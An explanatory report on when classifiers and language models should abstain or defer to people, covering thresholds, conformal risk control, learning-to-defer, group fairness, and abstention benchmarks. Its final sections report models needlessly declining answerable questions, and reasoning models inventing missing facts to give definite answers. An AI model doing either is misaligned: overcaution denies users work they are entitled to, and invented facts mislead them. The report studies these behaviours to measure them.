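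Rabanser and Papernot tested three sizes of neural network on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. They advise against histogram binning because it gives every case in a range the same confidence, which leaves to chance which of those cases the model declines.

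In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) argues for a stronger conclusion, that calibration is the wrong target. In tests on software that traces blood vessels in images of the retina, temperature scaling did not improve the choice of which pixels to leave to a person. But the scaling barely changed calibration either. The expected calibration error stayed at 0.038 with one measure of uncertainty and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 with the other, so the experiment can't show what successful recalibration would have done.

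The office needs calibrated probabilities if it derives its 0.95 threshold from costs, but only a reliable ranking of cases if it sets the threshold by counting errors on past cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer as a partial remedy. The housing office could use separate thresholds if the model were overconfident about approvals but not about refusals.

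### A threshold or a learned rule?

An organisation can add a threshold to a finished model or train a component, called a rejector, to decide which cases the model should decline. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes three designs. A separate rejector screens cases before the model receives them, a dependent rejector uses the model's output, and an integrated design trains prediction and rejection as one model. A confidence threshold is the simplest dependent rejector.

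El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a model could avoid all errors by abstaining from some cases. Suppose the office has an unwritten income limit in whole euros. Its past decisions include an approval at €1,900 and a refusal at €2,100, with none in between. Under every limit that fits these decisions, the office would approve an income of €1,900 or less and refuse one of €2,100 or more. A model cannot be wrong if it answers only where all these limits give the same result and declines the cases in between.

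They proved that no other error-free strategy can cover more cases. If the list of candidate rules is finite and one of them is perfect, the guaranteed maximum share of declined cases falls in inverse proportion to the number of past decisions, so ten times as many decisions reduce it to about a tenth. With an infinite list, such as every possible weighting of an applicant's details, an error-free model has to decline every case in some situations.

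The result also holds only if the past decisions contain no mistakes. With one wrongly recorded approval at €2,500, no limit would fit all the decisions. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to imperfect data by aiming only to match the best candidate rule. The exact method is too hard to compute in practice, so they used an approximation.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method for deciding which cases a trained network should decline. The user states an acceptable error rate, and the method sets a confidence threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted cases stays within that limit. The method doesn't improve how the network ranks cases by confidence, so a network that ranks them poorly has to decline more of them to meet the same limit.

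Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible one (reported in Mao, 2025, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*). They trained the model together with a rejector, which decides when to abstain, and included a penalty for abstaining in the training. This method did better than confidence thresholds in their experiments.

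To see why this can help, suppose the housing model is simple and treats a self-employed person's best month as a salary. It is confidently wrong about many self-employed applicants, so no confidence threshold will pick them out. A rejector that uses employment status can decline every self-employed applicant's case. If the model and rejector are trained together, the model no longer has to fit both employed and self-employed applicants, so it may become more accurate for the employed.

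This doesn't contradict Franc and colleagues' proof that a threshold is optimal, because that proof assumes the true probability of error in each case is known. Cortes and colleagues were concerned with models for which it isn't known.

For most offices, a threshold is still the better starting point. A director can read it, sign it and change it when the cost of a review changes, whereas a learned rejector trained for €10 reviews may need retraining. If the office finds a type of case on which the model is confidently wrong, it can add a written rule to decline that type, which does part of what a learned rejector would do.

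### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked on 10,000 past applications may have worked partly by chance. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. It uses a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the office did not use to train the model.

The office first chooses a limit, α, on the chance that the next application receives a wrong assessment. Abstentions do not count as wrong. It then takes the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies:

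(wrong assessments in the calibration set + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of calibration cases. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is wrong. With the office's 10,000 applications and a limit of 1 per cent, the condition allows up to 99 errors. The 0.95 threshold let through 70, so the office could lower it slightly. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, even a set with no errors would fail the condition, and the model would have to decline every case.

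The guarantee is that the chance of a wrong assessment on the next application is at most 1 per cent, averaged over all the calibration sets that the office might have drawn. It has limits that are easy to miss:

- It covers errors as a share of all applications, not only those the model assesses. If the lower threshold let through 99 errors in 7,300 assessments, the selective risk would be about 1.4 per cent.
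- An unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method offers a stronger kind of promise, that the threshold it chooses will meet the limit with high probability.
- It is an average over all applicants, so errors can still concentrate in one group.

The guarantee also assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which means that any order of them would have been equally likely. A new rent limit in January would break this assumption, because the right answers for December's applications followed the old limit. Calibrating only on applications that caseworkers had handled would also break it, since those were mostly the difficult ones. An office that learns the right answers months later, from audits, needs other guarantees.

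### Confident errors and changed populations

Raising the threshold removes an error only if the model was less confident about it than about most of its correct answers. Suppose the office raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 to remove the remaining 70 errors, but the model's confidence is above 0.99 for 60 of them. Caseworkers might then receive 3,000 more applications to prevent ten errors, which would cost €30,000 and save €2,000.

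Confident errors become more common when cases change. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the distortion grew, the models fell further short of the ideal ranking, and abstention no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. The housing model could fail in the same way after the January change by continuing to approve rents under the old limit with its usual confidence.

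The ranking can remain reliable on new data. Maganti tested the retinal software on two new sets of images without retraining it, and its accuracy fell by 6.5 points on a standard measure of overlap. Yet the chance that a wrongly labelled pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one stayed above 83 per cent, where 50 per cent would be guesswork. An office can't know in advance whether its own model's ranking will remain reliable, so it has to check accepted cases after any change in the rules, the forms or the applicants.

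### Unequal errors and unequal abstention

An abstention threshold that reduces the average error rate can increase it for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets, including photographs, chest X-rays and online comments. They chose tasks in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, accuracy rose slowly on one dataset, went up and down on three, and fell on the other.

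The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. If the model treats the missing tube as a sign that there is no fluid, it can be confident in its wrong answer.

Suppose a model correctly assesses 40 of 100 patients in a group. If it abstains on its 60 least confident answers, and only 10 of the remaining 40 are right, its accuracy falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetrical distributions of confidence, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model was right at least half the time before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise.

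Abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when it raises accuracy for all of them. On a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another, reducing average coverage (the share of cases answered) from 100 to 50 per cent raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst. The models also did worse on the worst-served group than a hypothetical comparison that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them across groups at random.

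Jones and colleagues found that training a model to minimise error for the worst-served group, instead of average error, was a partial remedy. The groups then had much closer accuracy before any abstention, and abstaining improved accuracy for the worst-served group too. But the developer has to know which group each training case belongs to, and many organisations don't record that.

The housing office could have the same problem. The next table divides its 10,000 past applications by employment status, with the threshold at 0.95.

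| Applicants | Applications | Assessed by the model | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 8,000 | 6,600 | 82.5% | 33 | 0.5% |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 37 | 9.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 70 | 1% |

The overall error rate is 1 per cent, but self-employed applicants fare worse than others in two ways. The model declines to assess four in five of them, who then wait for a caseworker, and it is wrong about almost one in ten of those it does assess.

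Methods that correct one inequality may worsen the other. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) adapts conformal risk control to keep every group's error rate within the same limit. It acknowledges that this does not equalise abstention, and that a group with a structurally high error rate will always have fewer cases assessed. In the housing office, a 1 per cent limit for the self-employed might leave only a few dozen of the 400 with an automatic answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the same people often face both more errors and more abstentions because models' predictions tend to be least certain for groups that are under-represented in their data.

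A model can abstain more often for some groups than for others without being unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions on the learning platform Eedi. When the models made predictions for 80 per cent of cases overall, they abstained on 19 to 22 per cent of cases for each gender. By school year, the rates were 15 to 18 per cent in Years 5 to 8 and 22 to 29 per cent in Years 9 to 11. The paper does not classify this difference as a fairness violation, on the grounds that no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases warranted.

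That argument is weaker when the difficulty comes from the developer's choices. If self-employed applicants are hard to assess because the office trained its model mostly on payslips, it can collect more of their accounts and tax returns. Until then, how much abstention harms them depends on how long they wait and how well the caseworker decides. The office should at least measure coverage and selective risk for each group, since the overall figures will look good whether or not these applicants are harmed.

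### Low confidence, unfamiliar cases and missing evidence

A model can be unfit to assess a case for different reasons, and each needs its own test because a single confidence threshold does not distinguish between them.

| Reason to abstain | Invented example | How the office detects it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The rent is €5 over the limit and may include heating | Confidence below the threshold | A caseworker's judgement |
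| Unfamiliar case | The applicant's employer pays partly in company shares | A measure of how far the case is from the training data | A caseworker now, and similar cases in later training |
| Missing evidence | The payslips stop in March | A list of required documents | The missing payslips |

Hendrickx and colleagues call abstention for the first reason "ambiguity rejection". It applies where similar cases have had different outcomes, or where the model is too simple for the pattern in the data. More training data of the same kind may not help. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a strict test for such cases. Suppose 400 past applicants have identical records and half of them qualified. Either approving or refusing them all would be wrong for 200, so the evidence rules out both answers and the model gives none. With only four such applicants, there would be too little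 evidence to rule out either answer, so the model would still give one. This avoids penalising small groups for their size, but the office would need another check for kinds of cases it has rarely seen.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty rejection as abstention in a region with little or no training data. Confidence alone is an unreliable test here, because a model can extend a familiar pattern to a strange case with high confidence. A separate rejector can instead compare each application with the training data before the model assesses it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this also makes the reason for declining a case clear, although such a rejector cannot learn from the model's mistakes.

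Missing evidence can make a case ambiguous, since two applicants may look alike only because the file leaves out what distinguishes them. The office can then ask for more evidence. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that further information is worth acquiring exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.90, and an extra payslip would raise this to 0.98 on average. Deciding now has an expected cost of €20, and a review costs €10. If a letter asking for the payslip costs €3 and the expected cost of error afterwards is €4, the total is €7, so sending the letter is the cheapest choice. The €3 should include the harm to the applicant of waiting for an answer.

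This calculation applies only to evidence the office is free to do without. If the law requires proof of income for every month, the office still needs the payslips, even if the model has a 99 per cent chance of guessing the income correctly. A list of required documents is enough to enforce this rule on a form with fixed fields. A language model that reads free text needs separate testing, because it may answer even when the text lacks the necessary facts.

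The office should check for missing evidence first, then for unfamiliar cases, and then apply the confidence threshold, because a confidence figure means little if the file is incomplete or unlike anything in the training data. It should also record which check stopped each case. If it records only "declined", a manager who sees 3,000 such cases cannot tell whether the office needs more caseworkers, more training data or a clearer request for payslips.

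## Who should decide the cases a model declines?

The housing office's threshold of 0.95 assumes that caseworkers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they err on 4 per cent of the cases they review. A review then costs €10 for the caseworker's time plus an expected €8 for mistakes (4 per cent of €200), or €18 in all. The model should abstain only when letting its assessment stand would cost more than that:

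200 × (1 − *p*) > 18

*p* < 0.91

So the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.91. If the model is 93 per cent confident in its decision on an application, the expected cost of error is €14, and sending the application to a caseworker costs €4 more than letting the model decide.

The office's overall error rate is also higher than the model's selective risk. At the old threshold, the model assessed 7,000 of 10,000 past applications and got 70 wrong, a selective risk of 1 per cent. Caseworkers with a 4 per cent error rate would get 120 of the other 3,000 wrong, which would bring the office's overall error rate to 1.9 per cent.

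The 4 per cent error rate may also be wrong for declined cases, which people tend to find difficult too. If caseworkers err on 12 per cent of them, a review costs €34 and the threshold falls to 0.83. An office that measured its caseworkers' error rate on ordinary files would therefore set the threshold too high.

A case should go to a person only if the person is expected to do better than the model by enough to cover the cost of the review. Here a review costs €10 and an error costs €200, so the caseworker's chance of error has to be more than 5 percentage points below the model's. The director's ban on automatic refusals still applies.

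### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses one average for all caseworkers and all cases. Learning to defer instead trains a rule that compares the model with the person on each type of case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who included the human's decisions in the loss that training minimises in *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

Two invented applications show the difference.

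| Application | Model's chance of error | Caseworker's chance of error | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the caseworker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten tenancy agreement | 7% | 0.5% | €14 | €11 |
| Irregular freelance income | 20% | 22% | €40 | €54 |

With a threshold of 0.91, the model would assess the handwritten agreement and decline to assess the freelancer's application. A rule that accounted for the caseworker's error rates would do the reverse. But for the freelancer, that is only the better of two poor options, because the chance of a wrong decision would still be one in five. The office should look for a specialist or better evidence before accepting that risk.

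Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model together with a rejector, which here passes cases to an expert instead of only declining them. For the housing office, the loss on a past application would be:

- €200 if the rule keeps the case and the model is wrong, and nothing if the model is right
- €10 if the rule defers and the caseworker is right, and €210 if the caseworker is wrong

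The aim is to minimize average loss. Montreuil and colleagues state the same problem for any number of experts, each with a fee. The best rule sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected loss, including the fee, given the information in its file.

This loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes only when the rule switches a case between the model and the caseworker. A small adjustment to the rule usually leaves the loss the same, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment helped. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, a surrogate loss. In a standard version, each option gets a weight equal to the highest possible cost, here €210, minus what that option would have cost.

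| Past case | Weight for the model | Weight for the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 210 | 200 |
| Only the model wrong | 10 | 200 |
| Only the caseworker wrong | 210 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

Training gives each option a share of the total score, and over many similar cases the best shares are proportional to the average weights. Suppose that for one type of application the model costs €20 on average and the caseworker €18. The average weights are 190 and 192, so the caseworker gets 50.3 per cent of the score and correctly receives the case. The margin is so narrow, however, that a small or unrepresentative sample could reverse the choice.

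A surrogate loss is consistent if bringing it close enough to its minimum also brings the real cost close to its own minimum. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate that extends cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For the standard version above, Montreuil and colleagues prove that imperfect routing adds a cost of at most 2√(*C* × *u*), where *C* is the highest possible cost and *u* is how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum. With *C* at €210 and *u* at €0.001, the office would lose at most about 92 cents per application compared with the best possible rule.

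This guarantee doesn't establish how many past cases the office needs to get that close. It also assumes that the rule can take any form, whereas a real one has to come from a limited family, such as weighted sums of an applicant's details. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that the early surrogate losses lack a further guarantee called realizable H-consistency. Without it, training may miss a perfect rule even when the chosen family contains one. Montreuil and colleagues also cite work showing that consistent losses can fit the data poorly in practice.

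### The data on human decisions

To train such a rule, the office needs the caseworkers' answers, the model's answers and the right answers for the same cases. Ordinary case files rarely provide all three. If caseworkers have handled only difficult applications, the files don't show how they would do on easy ones. If the office treats a caseworker's recorded decision as the right answer, the caseworker will appear never to err.

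The office would have to commission some decisions just for training. Standard methods need every caseworker to assess every past application. With three caseworkers and 10,000 applications, that means 30,000 assessments, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this work. For each past case, the method picks one expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the routing rules still under consideration disagree about the case. It then gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, so that the sample stays representative.

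In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40 per cent of the queries. At that rate, the housing office would save about 3,000 hours. But their theoretical bound on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert is right about every case, and a housing office will have some files that the model and all three caseworkers get wrong.

### When reviewers change or tire

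A deferral rule is fitted to the people whose decisions it learned from. If an experienced caseworker retires and her replacement doesn't know how the office treats heating charges, the rule will keep sending him tenancy agreements as if he did. Tailor and colleagues (2024) proposed training on a population of experts so that a rule can adapt to a new person from a small sample of that person's decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is related work on experts who change while the system is in use.

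A small sample gives only a rough estimate of one person's error rate, though. If a new caseworker gets four of 100 audited cases wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 per cent, and the corresponding threshold from 0.93 to 0.85. Most offices would do better to estimate error rates for a whole team and a few broad types of case.

If caseworkers' error rate rises from 4 to 9 per cent late in the day, a review costs €28 and the threshold should fall to 0.86, so the model decides more cases because the staff are tired. That may be correct for that afternoon, but the calculation includes only two options, the model and a tired caseworker. The office could also shorten the shift or hold the case until morning.

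### CoDoC

In 2023, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google, published CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images, in *Nature Medicine*. For each past scan, it needed only the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It used these to learn in which score ranges the clinicians had been more reliable than the model. A hospital could therefore add CoDoC to a model it had bought, without access to the model's workings.

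CoDoC was tested on past cases from breast cancer screening in the United Kingdom, where two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It would have reduced false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial models.

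The clinicians in these data read the full mix of scans, not just the difficult ones. Reading only deferred scans might make them more alert, because more of the scans would show cancer, or it might tire them. A retrospective study can't measure this effect.

In a prospective Swedish trial of a more cautious division of work, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomised about 80,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. In the first results, the AI group had 44 per cent fewer readings and 244 cancers detected, against 203 in the control group. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports using a model to decide how much human attention a case gets, but provides less evidence on leaving cases to the model alone.

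### 3,000 cases and 500 hours

Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 complete applications each month, in the same mix as past applications, and has kept the 0.95 threshold. The model declines 3,000 of them. At ten minutes each, these take 500 hours, as much time as reviewers already spend on the recommended refusals.

Exactly 500 hours a month is too few for the office to recover from a surge. When a new rent limit takes effect in January, the model may decline 4,500 applications. Caseworkers can finish only 3,000 that month, and since another 3,000 arrive every month after that, they never clear the backlog of 1,500. With 550 hours they could handle 3,300 a month, so they would carry over 1,200 and clear them in four months. The extra hours look like waste in an ordinary month, so they are an easy target for cuts.

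The order of the queue matters too. Taking the oldest cases first, though it seems fair, may leave a tenant who faces eviction on Friday behind 800 people who can safely wait. Taking the quickest first raises the number of cases closed each month but leaves families with complicated cases at the back. The office could sort cases by the date on which delay would start to cause serious harm, provided someone asks applicants about that date and no case can wait forever.

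A legal or internal deadline adds pressure without adding hours. A manager who can't hire has two tempting ways to meet it, and both look cheaper than they are:

| Change | Time saved | Value of the time | Extra wrong decisions | Cost of those decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut each review to eight minutes, if the error rate rises from 4 to 7 per cent | 100 hours | €6,000 | 90 | €18,000 |
| Lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 | 333 hours | €20,000 | 120 | €24,000 |

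The second row assumes that the model makes 200 errors on the 2,000 cases returned to it, where caseworkers would have made 80. The saving appears in this month's staffing figures, but the extra errors come to light later, and only if applicants appeal or an auditor checks, and the applicants bear much of the harm.

When the office has too few staff hours, it has to leave more cases to the model. It can do this openly by raising the price of a review in its calculation until staff can review all the declined cases. Raising the price from €10 to €28, for example, would put the threshold at 0.82. The director could then see how far the shortage had moved the threshold, and would have to sign the change. If cases differ in length, the office should also compare the benefit per minute, because a five-minute review that saves €15 is a better use of time than a half-hour review that saves €30.

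### READY: the same accuracy, different amounts of review

How much work a model leaves for people depends on how well its confidence distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, so a buyer can't infer the workload from accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a clinical audit task. An AI agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. Answers that meet a confidence threshold are accepted, and the rest go to a clinician.

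They calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement like this:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

For the housing office at its old threshold, this gives 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.96, or 98.1 per cent.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, where the lower confidence bound on reliability had to reach 76 per cent. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy without review.

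| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

If each review took ten minutes, the difference in review time over 10,000 cases would be 160 hours. Sonnet 5 also ended up more reliable and could be used with worse reviewers.

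No clinician reviewed any cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed on 90 per cent of the cases sent to them, and they acknowledge that the real rate may vary with the threshold because the selected cases may be harder. A hospital considering GPT-5.4 would therefore need evidence that its clinicians get at least 80.5 per cent of the routed cases right (last row of the table).

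The review percentages also depend on how many distinct confidence values a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only threshold that met the target on the first half of the cases sent every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet Qwen needed 61.9 per cent review and MiniMax 33.9 per cent. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing systems at a single target can therefore mislead, and a buyer should look at the amount of review across a range of targets.

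### Decide, defer or deviate: allocating donor kidneys

In the United States, an organ procurement organisation offers each kidney from a deceased donor to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while offers are made, and nearly 30 per cent of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. The organisation may depart from this order to place a kidney faster, but this passes over patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) studied which of these choices a model could safely recommend.

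Their models estimate the probability *p* that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody will accept it in time has a penalty of 1, and taking it out of sequence unnecessarily has a penalty of 0.5. Keeping it in sequence is therefore better when 1 − *p* is less than 0.5 × *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds.

The models consist of readable rules, such as a range of donor risk scores combined with a level of scarring in the kidney. One is a decision tree and the other is a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. For each rule, Pollack and colleagues calculated a 99 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate, using kidneys that were not used to create the rule. A model certifies an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. If several of the 80 rules apply to a kidney, they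 must all support the same action.

One rule covers kidneys with very high risk scores, extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval is 3.2 to 6.7 per cent, so the tree certifies that these kidneys should leave the sequence. Another rule covers low-risk kidneys with some fibrosis. Its interval of 48.6 to 71.0 per cent includes two-thirds, so the tree abstains.

The two models "resolved" 20,181 of the 21,574 test kidneys. Both certified the same action for 17,121, and only one certified an action for the other 3,060. The remaining 1,393 were deferred because the models either both abstained or certified opposite actions. A more complex model stood in for the human expert on these cases and got 70.4 per cent of them right, so the study contains no evidence about how well people would do.

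A certified rule can still be wrong about many individual kidneys. One certified rule for leaving the sequence has an interval of 49.9 to 66.3 per cent, so about half or more of the kidneys it covers would have been placed with a patient early. Where only the decision tree certified an action, it was right for 56.5 per cent of kidneys, compared with 65.8 per cent for the complex model on the same kidneys. Deferring every kidney that only one model had certified would have reduced the average cost from 0.143 to 0.135. As with the freelancer's application, whether to defer depends on how well the next decision-maker would do.

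All these rules come from past behaviour, and doctors may have been rejecting kidneys that they should have accepted. Pollack and colleagues therefore asked an AI agent built on GPT-6 to compare the 113 certified rules with medical literature and recommend one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Keep the rule's action for now | 62 |
| Defer | Have physicians review the cases, because the evidence is mixed or thin | 43 |
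| Deviate | Consider the opposite action, because newer evidence contradicts past practice | 8 |

All eight proposed deviations would keep kidneys in sequence that the models would have taken out of sequence. Six concern signs of acute kidney injury in the donor, which recent studies suggest do not necessarily make a transplant less likely to last.

Pollack and colleagues then calculated how many resolved kidneys would stay eligible for automation if an organisation followed the agent's advice. A kidney stayed eligible if at least one model still had a usable action for it after the audit, and 17,471 of the 20,181 did (86.6 per cent). The agent had sent 43 of the 113 rules to physicians, but many kidneys had support from both models, so losing one rule often left another in place. About 90 per cent of the kidneys that both models had certified stayed eligible, compared with 68 per cent of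 those certified by only one. A "deviate" rule also counted as usable, so "eligible" includes kidneys for which the audit would reverse the original action.

The 17,471 figure comes from applying a hypothetical policy and doesn't show that automating those decisions would be safe. The agent chose the literature and wrote its own criteria, under instructions that encouraged it to be permissive about deciding and deviating. Clinicians have not validated its conclusions.

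An office with too few caseworkers could use this approach to have them review rules. Reviewing each of the 113 rules for two hours would take 226 hours once, less than half the time that the 3,000 declined applications take every month. Caseworkers could find a rule that treats a freelancer's best month as a regular salary and correct it for all applicants. They would still need to open individual files to find details such as a tenancy agreement in which the rent includes heating.

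## Do language models decline to judge when the evidence is missing?

Most current language models will decline to judge if a question offers "insufficient evidence" as an answer, but some also decline questions they could have answered. The housing office needs to know how its own model behaves, because checking for required documents won't catch every gap in the evidence. Suppose an applicant submits every document on the list and writes that she "helps out at her sister's café", without mentioning pay. The file does not show whether she has a second income, so the language model reading the letter has to decline to judge, or a rule outside the model has to stop its answer.

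### Signals of uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers often average the log probabilities of the tokens it chose. If the model writes a rent of "€850" in two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the average is −0.16, equivalent to a probability of about 0.85 per token. The average depends partly on wording. A model that is equally likely to write "€850" or "850 euros" splits its probability between them, which lowers the average even if the model assigns almost no probability to any other rent.

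Stated confidence is the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is. That figure is generated text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

Agreement requires several answers to the same question. Suppose the model reads a tenancy agreement ten times and gives the rent as €850 seven times, €800 twice and €900 once. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread, using the share *p* of answers in each group:

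semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here it is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched, even if the model had misread the agreement the same way every time.

A developer can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. The office can turn each signal into an abstention rule by choosing a cut-off.

| Signal | The system abstains when | Main weakness |
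|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The average log-probability is too low | Wording affects it |
| Stated confidence | The stated figure is too low | Models may use only a few values |
| Agreement | Semantic entropy is too high | It needs several answers and misses repeated errors |
| Probe | The predicted chance of a right answer is too low | It needs training answers already marked right or wrong |

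Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than P(True), semantic entropy or a probe. But none of these signals directly tests whether the file contains the necessary evidence. For example, a model may be confident that people who help in cafés are unpaid, even if the file doesn't mention pay.

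### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had a false premise or no known answer. Others lacked a necessary fact. For example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

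Researchers measured how often different language models abstained when they should have, counting caveats and requests for clarification as abstention. The rate ranged from nearly 100 per cent on one dataset to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model did barely better than smaller ones.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. Two of them abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining. The written steps often contained expressions of doubt or an invented version of the missing fact, and then ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a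 problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct answers is partly to blame. Telling models when to abstain helped, without causing many more mistaken abstentions. But *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment by Setiawan on small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. It also points out that a model may need to answer one part of a question and decline another, for example when a tenancy agreement states the rent but not whether it includes heating.

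### Results for newer models

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Many newer models do much better when every question explicitly allows them to decline. *EarthRecord* (2026) used satellite images to test 12 models on questions about changes in land. Twelve of the questions lacked sufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Ten of the models declined in at least 30 of these 36 attempts. The table shows four of the models, with their results on questions they should have answered.

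| Model | Declined with insufficient evidence | Declined questions answerable by calculation | Declined questions answerable by recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 0.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 41.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra declined 25 of the recognition questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. If the housing office tested only incomplete files, Astra would look slightly better than Opus 5.5, and the office would not learn how many complete files Astra would send to caseworkers.

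A fairer test pairs each case with a version the model should decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Five of the eight models are shown here.

| Model | Abstained with the right answer available | Abstained with it removed | Difference in points |
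|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |

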